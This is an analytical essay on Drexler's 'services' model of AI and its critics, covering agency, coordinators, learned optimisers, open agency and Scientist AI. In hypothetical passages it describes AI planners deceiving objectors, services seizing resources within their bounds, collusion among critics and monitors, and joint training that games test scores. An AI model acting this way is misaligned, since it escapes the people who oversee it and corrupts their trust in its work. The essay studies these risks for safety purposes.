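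Gwern also argues that passively collected data have gaps. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human player would try them. A system that explores will have encountered the positions these strategies produce. Gwern admits that a system that makes its own choices is harder to build and can take far more computation to train, and that trial and error is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

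*GPT as an intelligence forklift* (2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares language models to forklifts, which add strength to whoever drives them but have no plans of their own. Barak estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation used to build a system such as GPT-3.5 went into predicting text, and the small remainder into making it useful afterwards. Nobody could run trillions of training steps if the model had to act and then wait for a reward. Replying to Gwern, Barak accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he described the two kinds of system as specialists rather than rivals, with the tool doing most of the intellectual work.

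Barak's proportion describes the systems of 2023, and the thin layer has become more important since. According to an OpenAI employee whose account is reported by the programmer Simon Willison, the company trains the models for Codex, its software engineering agent, with their "harness" in place, meaning the instructions and tools through which they act. The models therefore learn to use tools and work in repeated cycles during training. Even if the layer accounts for only a small share of the computation, it could account for a large share of the usefulness.

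Most of the actions in Gwern's catalogue control a computation, by choosing what to compute, which data to study or when to stop. AlphaGo's self-play, for example, changed only AlphaGo. A system can have great freedom over its own computation and no freedom to choose actions aimed at changing things outside it, such as prices, traffic or who controls the computers. Drexler's services already include programs that search for network designs or choose training settings.

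Gwern's own description of where the trend leads looks much like one of those services. A customer uploads some examples and a penalty for errors. A top-level network designs a system for the job, using what it has learned from thousands of earlier jobs, and the customer then sends new data to the finished system. The top-level network needs no goals about the outside world to do this, but it is a single component that learns across every kind of task and on which every customer depends. The second argument therefore weakens the claim that no component needs to be general more than it weakens the claim that none needs lasting goals.

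Gwern would object to a sharp line here, since he denies any hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. He has a point, because a system that chooses its own data may search the internet for them, and one that chooses its own experiments spends money and occupies machines. He suspects that even Google Maps is a "secret agent", because Google continually adjusts it to increase use and revenue, and drivers who follow its routes change the traffic. He also quotes Bostrom's warning that a sufficiently clever search for a solution might produce a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong makes what he calls a somewhat weaker argument. If a person asks a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it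 act.

These are reasons to watch the boundary, but they don't show that capable systems must cross it. Gwern's second argument shows only that systems will become agents over their own computation. His case for agency over the world rests on the economic argument, which is strong where people are slow and add little, but much weaker elsewhere. Neither argument shows that such an agent needs a goal that lasts beyond its task.

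### Whoever builds one first

Someone might build an agent with lasting goals for private advantage, even if it were no better than services at ordinary work. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this against Drexler's hope that services would give people time to prepare. Drexler imagined a period of "unopposed preparation", in which AI systems would design attacks and defences against each other, and well-funded security services would then monitor anyone able to do serious physical harm. Dai asked why this would be unopposed, since someone could connect several services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. Many people would be strongly tempted to do so if acting first offered a chance to take over the world before the defences were ready.

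Shah, answering as he thought Drexler would, said that the agent would be little more capable than everyone else's services, so its owner would gain no such power. Dai replied that the world would then need no special defence against agents, yet Drexler had written at length about one. Shah then gave his own reason to expect a delay. Current methods train systems over limited periods, and it is unclear how to train one to plan over very long ones. Two bounded services, a planner that thinks for an hour and an executor that carries out the next step of the plan, are generally intelligent when combined.

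Dai still worried that a bounded planner asked to cure cancer might produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone likely to object, and that a hurried builder could leave out whatever made the plans readable to people. Shah conceded this, but said the dangerous aims would then be in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought that would be easier to deal with, although he could not say exactly why. He agreed with Dai that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to settle it for everyone.

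The review example suggests how large the first mover's advantage might be. If connecting services is easy, rivals can do it too, and much of what the reckless builder gains is the time that others spend on reviews. Against rivals who review only the plan and the result, the builder finishes in 1 hour rather than 1.5, which is a small lead for anyone trying to take over. Rivals who review every step take six times as long as the builder, and that lead could grow quickly in research that speeds up further research. Those rivals would then be under pressure to review less, even if none of them wanted an agent. If connecting services is hard, as Drexler believed, the builder needs longer, and everyone else gets at least some of the delay Drexler hoped for. Dai thought connecting them would be simple, since a builder could join a planner to an executor and give them access to other services over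 the internet.

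## The argument that combining services takes general judgement

Dai's shortcut joins only two services, and the planner does nearly all the reasoning. Ngo considered the harder case, in which many narrow services have to do the work of one agent. In January 2019 he objected to Drexler's model on the grounds that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

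Suppose a laboratory is studying duplicate documents. A single strong service that designed, ran and interpreted the experiment would be nearly as hard to trust as an agent. Thirty weak services would be easy to test individually, but something would have to make them work together. Drexler needs services between these extremes, narrow enough to trust and capable enough to combine easily.

Ngo expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, for instance by learning from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding the law as people do. His doubts concerned the more powerful systems that would come later.

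### Work that resists splitting

Ngo gave the critique he was writing as an example of a task that does not split. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind as he wrote. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing during the writing. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how a single service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

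Getting the services to work together seems the more serious difficulty. A service for understanding sources could send the writing service a summary, but each sentence has to be fair to Drexler, and a summary made in advance won't cover every sentence. If the writing service checks each sentence with the other service, the two are close to being one system with a slow connection between its parts.

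Drexler points to organisations as evidence that complex work can be divided. Companies do things that no individual could because their members know different things. Organic chemistry has little to do with customer relations, so different people can learn the two at the same time, and managing a chemical plant overlaps only slightly with either. This is good evidence that knowledge can be divided, but weaker evidence that workers can be narrow, because every employee also has general problem-solving ability. For example, a chemist who receives an impossible order from the sales department will phone to find out what the customer really wants.

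Drexler also gives an example that doesn't involve people. A translation network from 2017 contained thousands of small "expert" networks, and a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. Nobody assigned the experts specialities, but during training they came to handle peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning. The example shows that a task can be divided even when it looks indivisible, but the division came from training, and no engineer would have designed it.

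Ngo could accept all of this, since he had no objection to modules as such. His second argument was that a system will be uncompetitive if people have to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. People don't know the best way to organise thinking, he argued, and end-to-end training was already beating hand-designed arrangements on fairly simple tasks. Shah had the same reservation, and wrote in his summary of Drexler that computer vision and language processing had both moved to end-to-end training and that robotics seemed to be following. He expected structured systems to arrive earlier because they need less computation, but he thought a single system would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

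Calling modules services is not very reassuring if nobody knows what the modules do. Ngo remarked that one could then call each lobe of the human brain a service. Drexler's safety case requires each service to have a known task, because otherwise testers have nothing specific to test it on.

Limiting the information each component receives is one safeguard that still works when training shapes the connections. Drexler notes that a component cannot pass on information it never had, whatever private code the components use among themselves. If the coding service never receives the laboratory's budget, it cannot pass the budget to the other services. This safeguard is useful for most of the services, but it does little for a coordinator, which needs access to the question, the program, the results and probably the budget.

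### Abilities that many services need

People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Ngo's third argument was that many services would likewise need similar faculties, and that it would be more efficient to build these once, in a single entity. It would be more efficient still if that entity could learn a new task as quickly as a person does, without retraining. He thought such an entity would be the sort of general system that people usually worry about.

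But services can share an ability without merging. Drexler suggests that a system for theoretical physics could call on a separate mathematics system. If developers train the physics system with access to the mathematics system and penalize duplication, the physics system won't develop the same ability itself. Suppose ten services need an ability that takes 100 units of effort to develop, and connecting each service to a shared version takes 5. Developing the ability separately for each service takes 1,000 units, sharing it takes 150, and merging the services takes 100. Sharing therefore saves 850 units, compared with 900 for merging.

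The example assumes that the ability is easy to call on, which is fair for mathematics. But at almost every step, a service needs to judge what is relevant, and connecting that ability would take far more than 5 units. A shared reasoning service would also be general. Replacing it with a weaker one would worsen results on every kind of task, which is one of the two signs of a core. The shared service would lack the other sign as long as it only answered requests and left the rest of the system to decide what to do.

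### The service in charge

In Ngo's fourth argument, an overseer decides what to do. Even if every module is bounded and good at its job, combining modules for a new task requires a broad understanding of the world. An overseer with its own goals could pursue them using the modules. Ngo also thought the overseer would need arbitrarily long episodes, because it has to carry out complex plans and monitor them to the end.

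Shah answered that a service can have broad understanding, as translation shows, and agreed that an overseer with long-term goals would be dangerous. Even then, he said, people could watch which services it called for which tasks, and limit the information that reached each one. Drexler has a similar proposal. People would expect a system that organised food production to call on services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to a very different kind of service would stand out. The method would work less well on a research coordinator, which may have good reasons to call on almost any service. In the duplicates project, a request for a persuasion service would look odd, but a request for more computers would not.

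Long episodes may be avoidable, but short ones can favour quick results over better slow ones. Suppose a laboratory restarts its coordinator every Monday and scores it on the week's results. A quick experiment yields 1 unit of knowledge each week, while a slow one yields 10 units after four weeks. Over four weeks the slow experiment yields 10 units to the quick one's 4, but a coordinator that maximizes only its weekly score will choose the quick one every time. The laboratory can correct this by giving credit for unfinished work, but then a person or a service has to judge what a quarter of an experiment is worth. The coordinator does have a shorter-term goal, but whoever sets the weekly score now has to take the long view.

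A bounded goal also does not guarantee modest behaviour within the bound. Shah had said that a service could be perfectly rational about a bounded goal. Ngo asked what such a service would do if it saw a way to seize far more resources, since declining would be irrational given its goal and accepting would be unsafe. Shah replied that it would seize them, and that the hope was that no such opportunity would exist within the time limit. This hope is reasonable for a translation that takes a minute, but much less so for a project that takes six months.

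### Where the delegation stops

Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer the overseer argument by proposing to build the overseer from bounded services. Shah said he would give the same answer, and agreed with Ngo that everything then depends on how well tasks decompose. The answer fits Drexler's report, in which coordinating other services is itself a service.

Dividing the coordinator into a splitting service, an assigning service and a checking service raises the same problem again, because something has to decide when each one runs and what happens when the checker rejects the work. If another coordinator decides, the problem repeats. The regress ends without a general AI agent if the top level is a fixed script that always calls the three in order, or a simple rule such as "take the plan with the highest score", or if a person makes the top-level split. Assigning is probably the easiest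 part to keep narrow, since much of it is matching tasks to services.

Shah compared Drexler's services to iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI in which a system breaks a hard question into subquestions, and breaks those up in turn, until a basic agent can answer them. If each question is split into ten, three rounds take 111 splits and produce 1,000 final questions. Nearly all of these splits may be routine, but if the first is wrong, the system will have gathered up to 1,000 correct answers to questions that don't matter.

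Nobody has a top-level split ready for a new problem. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Dai gave an example when he asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past examples to learn from, and they may be a poor guide to a technology unlike them. Dai thought a narrow system would easily miss the novel consequences. A general reasoner might find them, but it could also replace many of the narrow services, and the world would then no longer fit Drexler's model. Shah admitted that he couldn't say how the prediction service would work. He understood the model as an extrapolation from past progress, in which AI will do more and more complex tasks, one domain at a time. The extrapolation may be right, but it doesn't explain how the regress would end.

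Choosing a research question shows how far a fixed division of work between services can go. One service could list the open questions in a field, and others could estimate each question's chance of an answer, its value and its cost. A simple rule would multiply chance by value and divide by cost. A question with a 50 per cent chance, a value of 10 and a cost of 5 scores 1. One with a 10 per cent chance, a value of 200 and a cost of 10 scores 2, so the system would choose the second question despite its lower chance of an answer. This is a sensible way to choose from a list, but the system cannot choose a question that is not on the list, and its estimates of value are least reliable for questions unlike any that people have answered before.

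Noticing that an experiment measured the wrong thing is harder to split between services. Suppose that removing duplicates makes a model *worse* at arithmetic. The filtering service was set to delete any passage more than 90 per cent similar to another. Because "12 + 7 = 19" looks similar to "12 + 8 = 20", it deleted most of the worked sums in the training data, and the experiment measured the effect of losing arithmetic examples. Checking each service separately would find no fault, since each did its task correctly. To notice the mistake, a person or a service has to know what the filter was for, how it treats short passages, and what a page of sums looks like, and has to combine these facts without being asked to.

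Drexler could fairly reply that once somebody has found a mistake, a growing collection of services can add a routine check for it, so each kind of mistake needs judgement only once. How much this helps depends on how many kinds there are. Suppose every project has one mistake and all kinds are equally common. If there are 20 kinds, a checklist built up over 100 projects has about a 99 per cent chance of covering the mistake in the next one. If there are 1,000 kinds, the chance is about 10 per cent. Services should therefore do well in mature fields, where the kinds of mistake are few and well known, and worse at the frontier.

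When Ngo and Yudkowsky later debated the difficulty of making AI safe, Ngo predicted that AI would become superhuman at theorem proving, programming and many types of scientific research while still far from general, because systems that could do little else had already mastered chess, Go and protein folding. Yudkowsky could accept that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before it became catastrophic, but not that it might design new nanomachinery by then, which he called a different order of problem. Mathematics has one advantage that bears on the regress, which is that a program can check a formal proof step by step. A fixed rule at the top will therefore reject an invalid proof, however the services below produced it. No program can check an experiment in this way to confirm that it measured what its designers intended.

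Yudkowsky also saw little safety in a system that makes plans and leaves others to carry them out. He argued that its thinking can't differ much from an agent's, because anyone can add a switch that sends its output to a motor. This is a fair warning about putting all the judgement into a planning service, but it leaves open whether the planner has any goals once it has delivered the plan.

### What repair is worth

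Laboratories will want a coordinator with judgement to oversee the services, because catching errors at each step makes a long project more likely to succeed. Suppose a project passes through ten services in a row, each of which succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The project succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A coordinator that catches and fixes half the failures raises the success rate of each step to 97.5 per cent and that of the project to 0.975¹⁰, or about 78 per cent. Without the coordinator, developers would have to halve the failure rate of all ten services to do as well.

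Some of that gain needs no judgement. If a fifth of the failures are crashes and missing files, a script can detect them and rerun the step, which takes the project from 60 to 66 per cent. The remaining 11 or 12 points come from recognising failures that nobody wrote a rule for. To do that, the coordinator needs to know roughly what a good result looks like at every stage.

| Coordinator | Each step succeeds | Ten-step project succeeds |
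|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Script that fixes a fifth of failures | 96% | 66% |
| Fixes half of failures | 97.5% | 78% |
| Fixes half, but spoils 1 sound result in 100 | 96.6% | 70% |
| Fixes four-fifths of failures | 99% | 90% |

A coordinator with bad judgement can also spoil sound results. One that fixes half the failures but spoils one sound result in a hundred loses almost half its advantage. If it spoils more than about 2.6 per cent of sound results, the project would do better without it. A laboratory could reasonably prefer the script until it had a coordinator it trusted to leave sound results alone.

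The same arithmetic applies to Ngo's dilemma. Suppose developers make the ten services safer by splitting each into three. If all thirty are still 95 per cent reliable, the project succeeds only 21 per cent of the time. To get back to 60 per cent, each smaller service has to be 98.3 per cent reliable. Narrower services often are more reliable, so this may be achievable, but where it isn't, the laboratory needs a better coordinator to make up the difference. The calculation also leaves out mistakes like the deleted sums, which occur without any service failing and have more places to occur as the number of connections between services grows.

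### Learned search in the coordinator

A coordinator with good judgement could still be harmless, depending on how it arrives at its judgements. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe is a network that becomes an optimiser itself, searching for plans that serve an objective nobody chose. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the optimising. Neural networks that classify images are generally similar, in that training did the optimising and produced a network with well-tuned responses to its inputs.

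In the toy model, learned search becomes more favourable as the number of situations grows, and in the invented example it becomes worthwhile once there are more than 10. A service that runs experiments may face 10 or fewer, but a coordinator for all of a laboratory's research looks certain to face more.

But the model counts only situations that need completely different policies. A coordinator might handle a thousand projects the same way, by splitting the work, assigning the parts and checking the results. The count would then be close to 1, and the argument would be very weak. Drexler's view that coordination is one more specialism in effect assumes that this count is low.

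Hubinger and colleagues have another argument that applies even if he wins the bet. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and a search procedure is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. For example, a network could get through one long maze by storing every turn or by storing a short method for solving mazes. If the pressure towards compactness is strong enough, training on that maze could produce a network that solves all mazes. They expect the effect to be strongest where the details vary widely but the high-level structure stays the same. Their examples are chess, Go and shogi, but the description fits research projects under one coordinator equally well.

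Memory also favours learned search, because a system that can store intermediate results can search for longer. A coordinator needs memory to keep a record of its project. Reasoning about people may favour learned search too, since people often search for ways to get what they want, and a system that models this could reuse the same machinery for its own search. Unlike a service that only runs programs, a coordinator has to work out what its users meant by their request.

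One reply is that Drexler's proposal to charge services for computation should discourage learned search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalising a network for the time it takes has this effect, because the network then does better to rely on reactions it already has. They also suggest that penalising size *encourages* learned search, which is awkward for Drexler's short learning kernel, although a kernel that knows so little about the world would leave the search with few possible goals.

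Engineers can also write the search themselves. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi in 2019 combined a hand-written search with learned estimates of which moves were good. A coordinator could likewise use an ordinary program to compare candidate plans and a network to rate them, which would keep the search open to inspection. The network would still have to rate plans unlike any it was trained on, and another component would have to generate the plans.

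All of this is theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues reported no experiments in their 2019 paper, and they said that existing systems certainly did not produce dangerous learned optimisers and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser at all. Their reasoning does suggest that if learned search appears anywhere in a collection of research services, it is most likely to appear in the coordinator. Finding it there would not show that the coordinator had lasting goals, because the coordinator could search hard for a plan for the current project and then stop.

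### Whether the whole system is an agent

Drexler also considers whether the services together could amount to one agent, even if no single service is one. The usual test is based on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

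Drexler first shows that the test is easy to pass. A system passes if it never does anything, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once and so has no chance to be inconsistent. A highly intelligent service can also pass without having goals beyond its task.

He then argues that a collection of agents can fail the test even if every member passes. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and game theory has many cases in which rational agents reach a result that is worse for all of them. Suppose three services vote on which experiment to run. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function for the group would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than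 A, which is impossible.

Drexler considers disagreement among services useful. One service can propose an action and another can criticise it, and a client who distrusts one can ask its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. He adds that services that are fixed functions cannot negotiate, so they cannot adapt to one another's purposes.

His argument refutes the claim that a system of rational agents *must* be a single agent, but it doesn't show that a useful research system won't be one. If a laboratory's services kept switching from C to B to A and back to C, the laboratory would waste money on abandoned experiments and would soon replace the vote with a single score. Developers therefore have good reasons to remove the inconsistencies that keep a collection of services from acting like one agent.

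A commenter on Shah's summary described how this could happen through training. If one language service supports a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator, it makes sense for all three to send information about their errors back to it, so that it improves in the ways they need. If every service does this, the whole network learns from its final results. The commenter conjectured that if such a network can be described as a single chain of calculations through which error signals flow backwards, it is equivalent to *some* agent that maximises a utility function. The commenter doubted that this description would usefully fit most collections of services, especially those that create new services as they go, and suggested a range of cases between fully separate and fully joint training. Another participant broadly agreed, and worried mainly that people would become unable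 to read the signals passing between the services.

The conjecture is less alarming than it sounds, because any system is equivalent to a maximiser of some utility function. One can always invent a function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap maximises such a function. The vote among A, B and C fails the test only because the test leaves out everything about the situation except the three experiments. Training a network to maximise a score also does not put that score inside the network as a goal.

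Joint training does, however, change what each service learns to do. A filtering service trained on its own score removes duplicates, but one trained on the model's final result in arithmetic may learn to keep any passage that resembles the test problems, because models trained on those passages score higher. The test problems would then leak into the training data without any service planning it, and a coordinator trained on the same final result would have no incentive to prevent this.

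How far ahead such a system optimises depends on how long a period the final score covers. If developers score each project separately, training favours services that make a single project look successful. If the score covers ten years of projects, training can favour a filter that sacrifices this year's results for later ones, even though the filter keeps no memory between jobs.

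## Defences that accept a general model but deny it lasting goals

When Drexler and his critics argued about services in 2019, they mostly imagined engineers training a separate system for each job. That picture is now out of date, because a single large language model, trained to predict text, can translate, write code, plan an experiment or review the result, depending on its instructions. One such model can fill all six roles in the duplicates project.

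Sharing a model in this way saves a lot of work. Suppose it takes 100 units of effort to train a specialised system from scratch, while a general model takes 1,000 and adapting it to each job takes 5. For 20 jobs, separate training takes 2,000 units and the shared model takes 1,100. A twenty-first job would add 100 units with separate training but only 5 with the shared model. Developers may still make smaller, specialised copies because these cost less to run, but the copies can inherit the original's faults.

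Defenders of automating research through bounded services have therefore had to accept that a general model will do much of the work, but they now argue that it can do so without goals that outlast its task.

### What Drexler gave up in 2023

In 2023 Drexler commented on each section of his report in the light of language models. He thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he now wrote that general abilities can support focused roles, since further training or a suitable prompt is enough to turn a general model into a translator or a programmer.

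His argument that a unified agent must be more complex than a set of services weakened the most. Language models suggested how one system could have a broad range of functions, which he judged undercut the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also found that general agentic systems might be more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than equally capable groups of task-focused ones. He attributed the interest in unitary agents to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights.

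Language models also gave Drexler some new support. A model that learns by predicting text acquires a great deal of knowledge without acting in the world or trying to achieve anything in it. In 2019 it had seemed that AI might need long training by trial and error in human-like environments to acquire such knowledge. Drexler thought it less dangerous for a model to learn about the world from text and need trial and error only for particular tasks.

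He clearly kept the claim about self-modification, one of the four in his original case. Language models already produced training data for other models and gave feedback on their answers, without any system having to rewrite itself. He also kept the claims that no component needs lasting goals and that unified agents offer no compelling value.

In practice, he gave up the claim that no component needs general problem-solving. He never wrote that research requires a general component, and a collection of narrow services might do without one, but his later defence does not depend on that possibility. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". Their goals would be bounded and spread across many parts of the system, so he expected their failures to be milder.

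### The open agency model

The open agency model, which Drexler also proposed in 2023, is a way of organising models that may all be general. An agency in this sense is an organisation that separates jobs a single agent would do internally.

- Several generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose different plans, most of which nobody will use.
- Other models criticise and compare the plans.
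- People choose a plan, with the critics' help.
- Task-focused agents carry out the plan in steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor the results and suggest revisions.

The small model's score of 100 per cent is much less of a problem for this arrangement than for six narrow services. A general model that monitors the results can report that the score is too good. The proposers might then suggest repeating the run, writing a fresh test, or searching the training data for the test problems. A critic can point out that repeating the run would probably give the same score whether or not there was a leak. The researcher chooses to search the training data, and a coding agent does it.

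Drexler recommended this arrangement for work that needs many skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. A single agent may be efficient and harmless at driving or playing board games, where decisions come quickly and one person could do the job. A research programme is work of the first kind, but finding a software bug is often more like driving.

He also warned against reading the division of roles as a division of ability. The same model, however capable, could in principle fill every role. In that case, replacing it with a weaker one would worsen performance on every kind of task, and the original model would do most of the directing, so it would look very much like a core. The argument for safety then depends on what people ask the model to do, what information it receives, and what its outputs can change, rather than on what it is able to do.

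A planner that receives its goal as a prompt has no goal of its own to defend, so people can change the goal by writing another prompt. The planner also has to write its plan down because other components will carry it out, whereas an agent that both plans and acts can leave its reasons unstated. Drexler added that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

Drexler also used this model to answer Ngo, who had argued that end-to-end training would beat arrangements designed by people. He replied in effect that this is a lesson about how to train models, and that a single universal model doesn't imply a single universal prompt. Adding a role may take no more than another prompt and some computing. He asked why a model that can do everything shouldn't fill separate roles that people can inspect. One reason is Gwern's point that waiting for people takes time.

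A more serious objection is that, even if the work is divided, a model that can plan original research might also be able to write a plan that serves some purpose of its own but looks harmless to everyone who reads it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a January 2025 essay that reuses part of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that even if the planner is highly capable, such a plan would succeed only if the critics and monitors went along with it, and that developers can make this very unlikely.

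Collusion is harder among many different systems with opposed tasks and limited communication than among a few similar ones that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It is harder still if one defector is enough to expose it. Drexler also recommends applying fixed models to a series of problems, so that each decision is "history-blind" and no system can reward another for past cooperation.

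This is a good argument for an agency made of different models. A laboratory that fills every role with copies of one model loses much of the protection, because the copies share histories and objectives, which Drexler lists among the conditions that help collusion. Experiments are needed to determine how independent such copies are as critics.

### Generality as a speciality

Since 2024, Drexler has written at length in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays, about AI systems that organise other AI systems. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), the essay most relevant to the coordinator, he argues that specialised models will multiply and that large general models will increasingly direct them.

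His economic argument begins with the cost of training. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text is itself roughly proportional to *N*, so

training cost ∝ *N* × *N* = *N*².

A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore costs a hundredth as much to train. The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters could pay for 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times as many. Each small model would also be much cheaper to run.

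The calculation covers only computing. Someone must still decide where specialisation is worthwhile, collect suitable data, and recognise when a specialist model has been given a task it can't handle. Drexler grants that this work has made general models the easier choice so far, and expects AI assistance to reduce it. The calculation is also weaker evidence that specialist models can share judgement than that they can hold more knowledge. Ten thousand small models may together contain far more knowledge of chemistry and law than one large model, even if none of them can explain why a filter deleted most of the arithmetic.

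Drexler expects large models to specialise in understanding requests, keeping track of context and high-level reasoning, while smaller models supply depth and speed. He writes that "generality itself becomes a specialty". One of his examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The tools contain much of the expertise, but the language model decides which of them to use.

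So he treats the coordinator as a general component. In 2019 he described combining unlike subsystems as one more specialty, and Ngo replied that it takes a broad understanding of the world. The 2025 essay still uses the word "specialty", but in a sense that is close to Ngo's position. They still disagree about whether a coordinator with that understanding must be a dangerous agent.

Drexler compares the coordinator to the prefrontal cortex, a computer's central processor, and the prime contractor on a large project. But a processor directs other components without having goals of its own, while a prime contractor wants to win the next contract. Drexler calls the word "agentic" more fashionable than illuminating, and holds that the ability to coordinate matters more than agency. That is a fair explanation of why these systems are useful, but anyone arguing that they are safe has to say which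 comparison fits.

He does suggest that developers could limit the coordinator by filtering its training data and letting it consult outside sources selectively, since it needs to know what to ask rather than all the answers. A research coordinator might, for example, know little about people or politics. Like the learning kernel of 2019, it might know too little to suspect a leak. But it doesn't need to know about most subjects outside its field, so filtering could still remove a lot that would help it deceive or manipulate people.

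The essay also warns that a model that is good at little except orchestration could direct enormous resources, so testing it alone would make it look much less powerful than it is.

### Why a capable model might want nothing

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as a cornerstone of Drexler's work. Drexler made the fullest case for this in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025), where he argued that people expect intelligent systems to have drives because every intelligence they have met came from biological evolution. He later admitted that the title dropped important qualifiers, and in January 2026 he published a revised version as *The Resource Frame*.

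Drexler argues that animals and AI systems are selected for different things. An animal that fails to preserve itself usually leaves no descendants, so everything about its mind evolved to serve survival. Machine learning selects parameters that perform well on training tasks, which do not include the model's own survival. He concludes that current systems have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. He compares them to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, and worries that systems selected to please people may eventually weaken people's judgement.

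He contrasts this with "contingent agency", which arises from particular choices about how to train or use a system. It can come from trial-and-error training in an environment, imitation of the goal-directed people who wrote the training text, a design that keeps a goal in place over time, or a company's pursuit of profit. *The Resource Frame* denies that a drive to survive comes with intelligence by default, but it doesn't deny that AI systems can pursue goals or that Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals is correct when its conditions hold.

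This is a convincing reply to the claim that intelligence brings a survival instinct, but Bostrom's argument requires only a goal that extends into the future. The defence therefore depends on whether research systems will have such goals, and the conditions Drexler lists as contingent are common in systems people build for long projects.

He argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because his opponents must show that *every* sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, while he need only show that some designs avoid it. This is a sound reply to the claim that danger is inevitable. But a laboratory deciding whether to trust its own system needs to know that it has built one of the safe designs, and a proof that such designs exist doesn't establish that.

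Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of the series he wrote around the turn of 2026, has the same strength and the same gap. In it he writes that bounded tasks don't give rise to convergent instrumental goals. This is true after a task's deadline, but until then Bostrom's reasons for expecting such goals still apply, and a budget helps only if the system can't get round it.

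### Scientist AI

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2025, though they started out more worried. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals. Drexler relies mainly on how people organise models, whereas Bengio wants to change what developers train. He allows that today's language models may have goals, since they learn to imitate people and then to earn approval.

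In the proposed system, a world model produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability, and an inference system uses those theories to answer questions. The system treats a sentence in the data as evidence that somebody wrote it, but not necessarily as evidence that it is true. Its answers are probabilities, and it should have no preference about what people do with them. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. One intended use is as a guardrail, which estimates the chance that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

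A Scientist AI could also help to choose experiments, by estimating how much each is likely to reduce uncertainty. Let *H* be the uncertainty about which theory is right, measured in bits, so that two equally likely theories give an uncertainty of one bit. The expected gain from an experiment is

gain = *H*(before) − Σ *P*(result) × *H*(after that result),

where the sum covers every possible result.

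Suppose there are two equally likely explanations of the perfect arithmetic score, a leak and real ability. The model has a 90 per cent chance of doing badly on a fresh test if there was a leak, and a 10 per cent chance if its ability is real. The fresh test then has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. A search of the training data that gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time has an expected gain of 0.92 bits. Repeating the original run has no gain, because it produces a high score under either explanation. If the search takes ten hours and the fresh test takes one, the test gains more per hour.

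Bengio's proposal doesn't require the system to have the goal of finding the answer. The system estimates how likely each result would be under each theory, and an ordinary program does the calculation from those estimates. But the system does need general problem-solving ability, because it has to think of a possible explanation before the program can evaluate it. Like Drexler's later work, the proposal accepts a general model and tries to remove its goals.

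One objection is that choosing experiments well is already goal-directed, because good research requires planning further ahead than the single experiment the formula considers. Suppose a laboratory gains half a bit of information a day with its present computers. If it used the first two days to obtain more computers, it would learn nothing on those days but one bit a day afterwards, for a total of 8 bits over ten days instead of 5. A rule that maximises information over ten days would therefore select getting the computers, which is a case of resource acquisition, one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, while a rule that maximises only the next day's information never would.

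The objection is right that long-range planning brings the problem back, but it doesn't show that a Scientist AI must do such planning. A person can decide about the computers, and the system can choose the daily experiments. This makes the research slower or less fully automatic, and the laboratory will be tempted to lengthen the period that the rule covers. Somebody could also build an agent from a system with no preference about the outcome, by repeatedly asking it what a capable agent would do next and carrying out each answer.

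### Whether short calls prevent lasting goals

Both proposals work best with a general model that people use in short, separate calls. Each call starts with the same fixed parameters and whatever text the model receives, and ends when the model returns an answer. The call changes nothing inside the model, so a plan formed in one call can't carry over to the next. Drexler points out that even proposing a ten-year plan can be a task of this kind.

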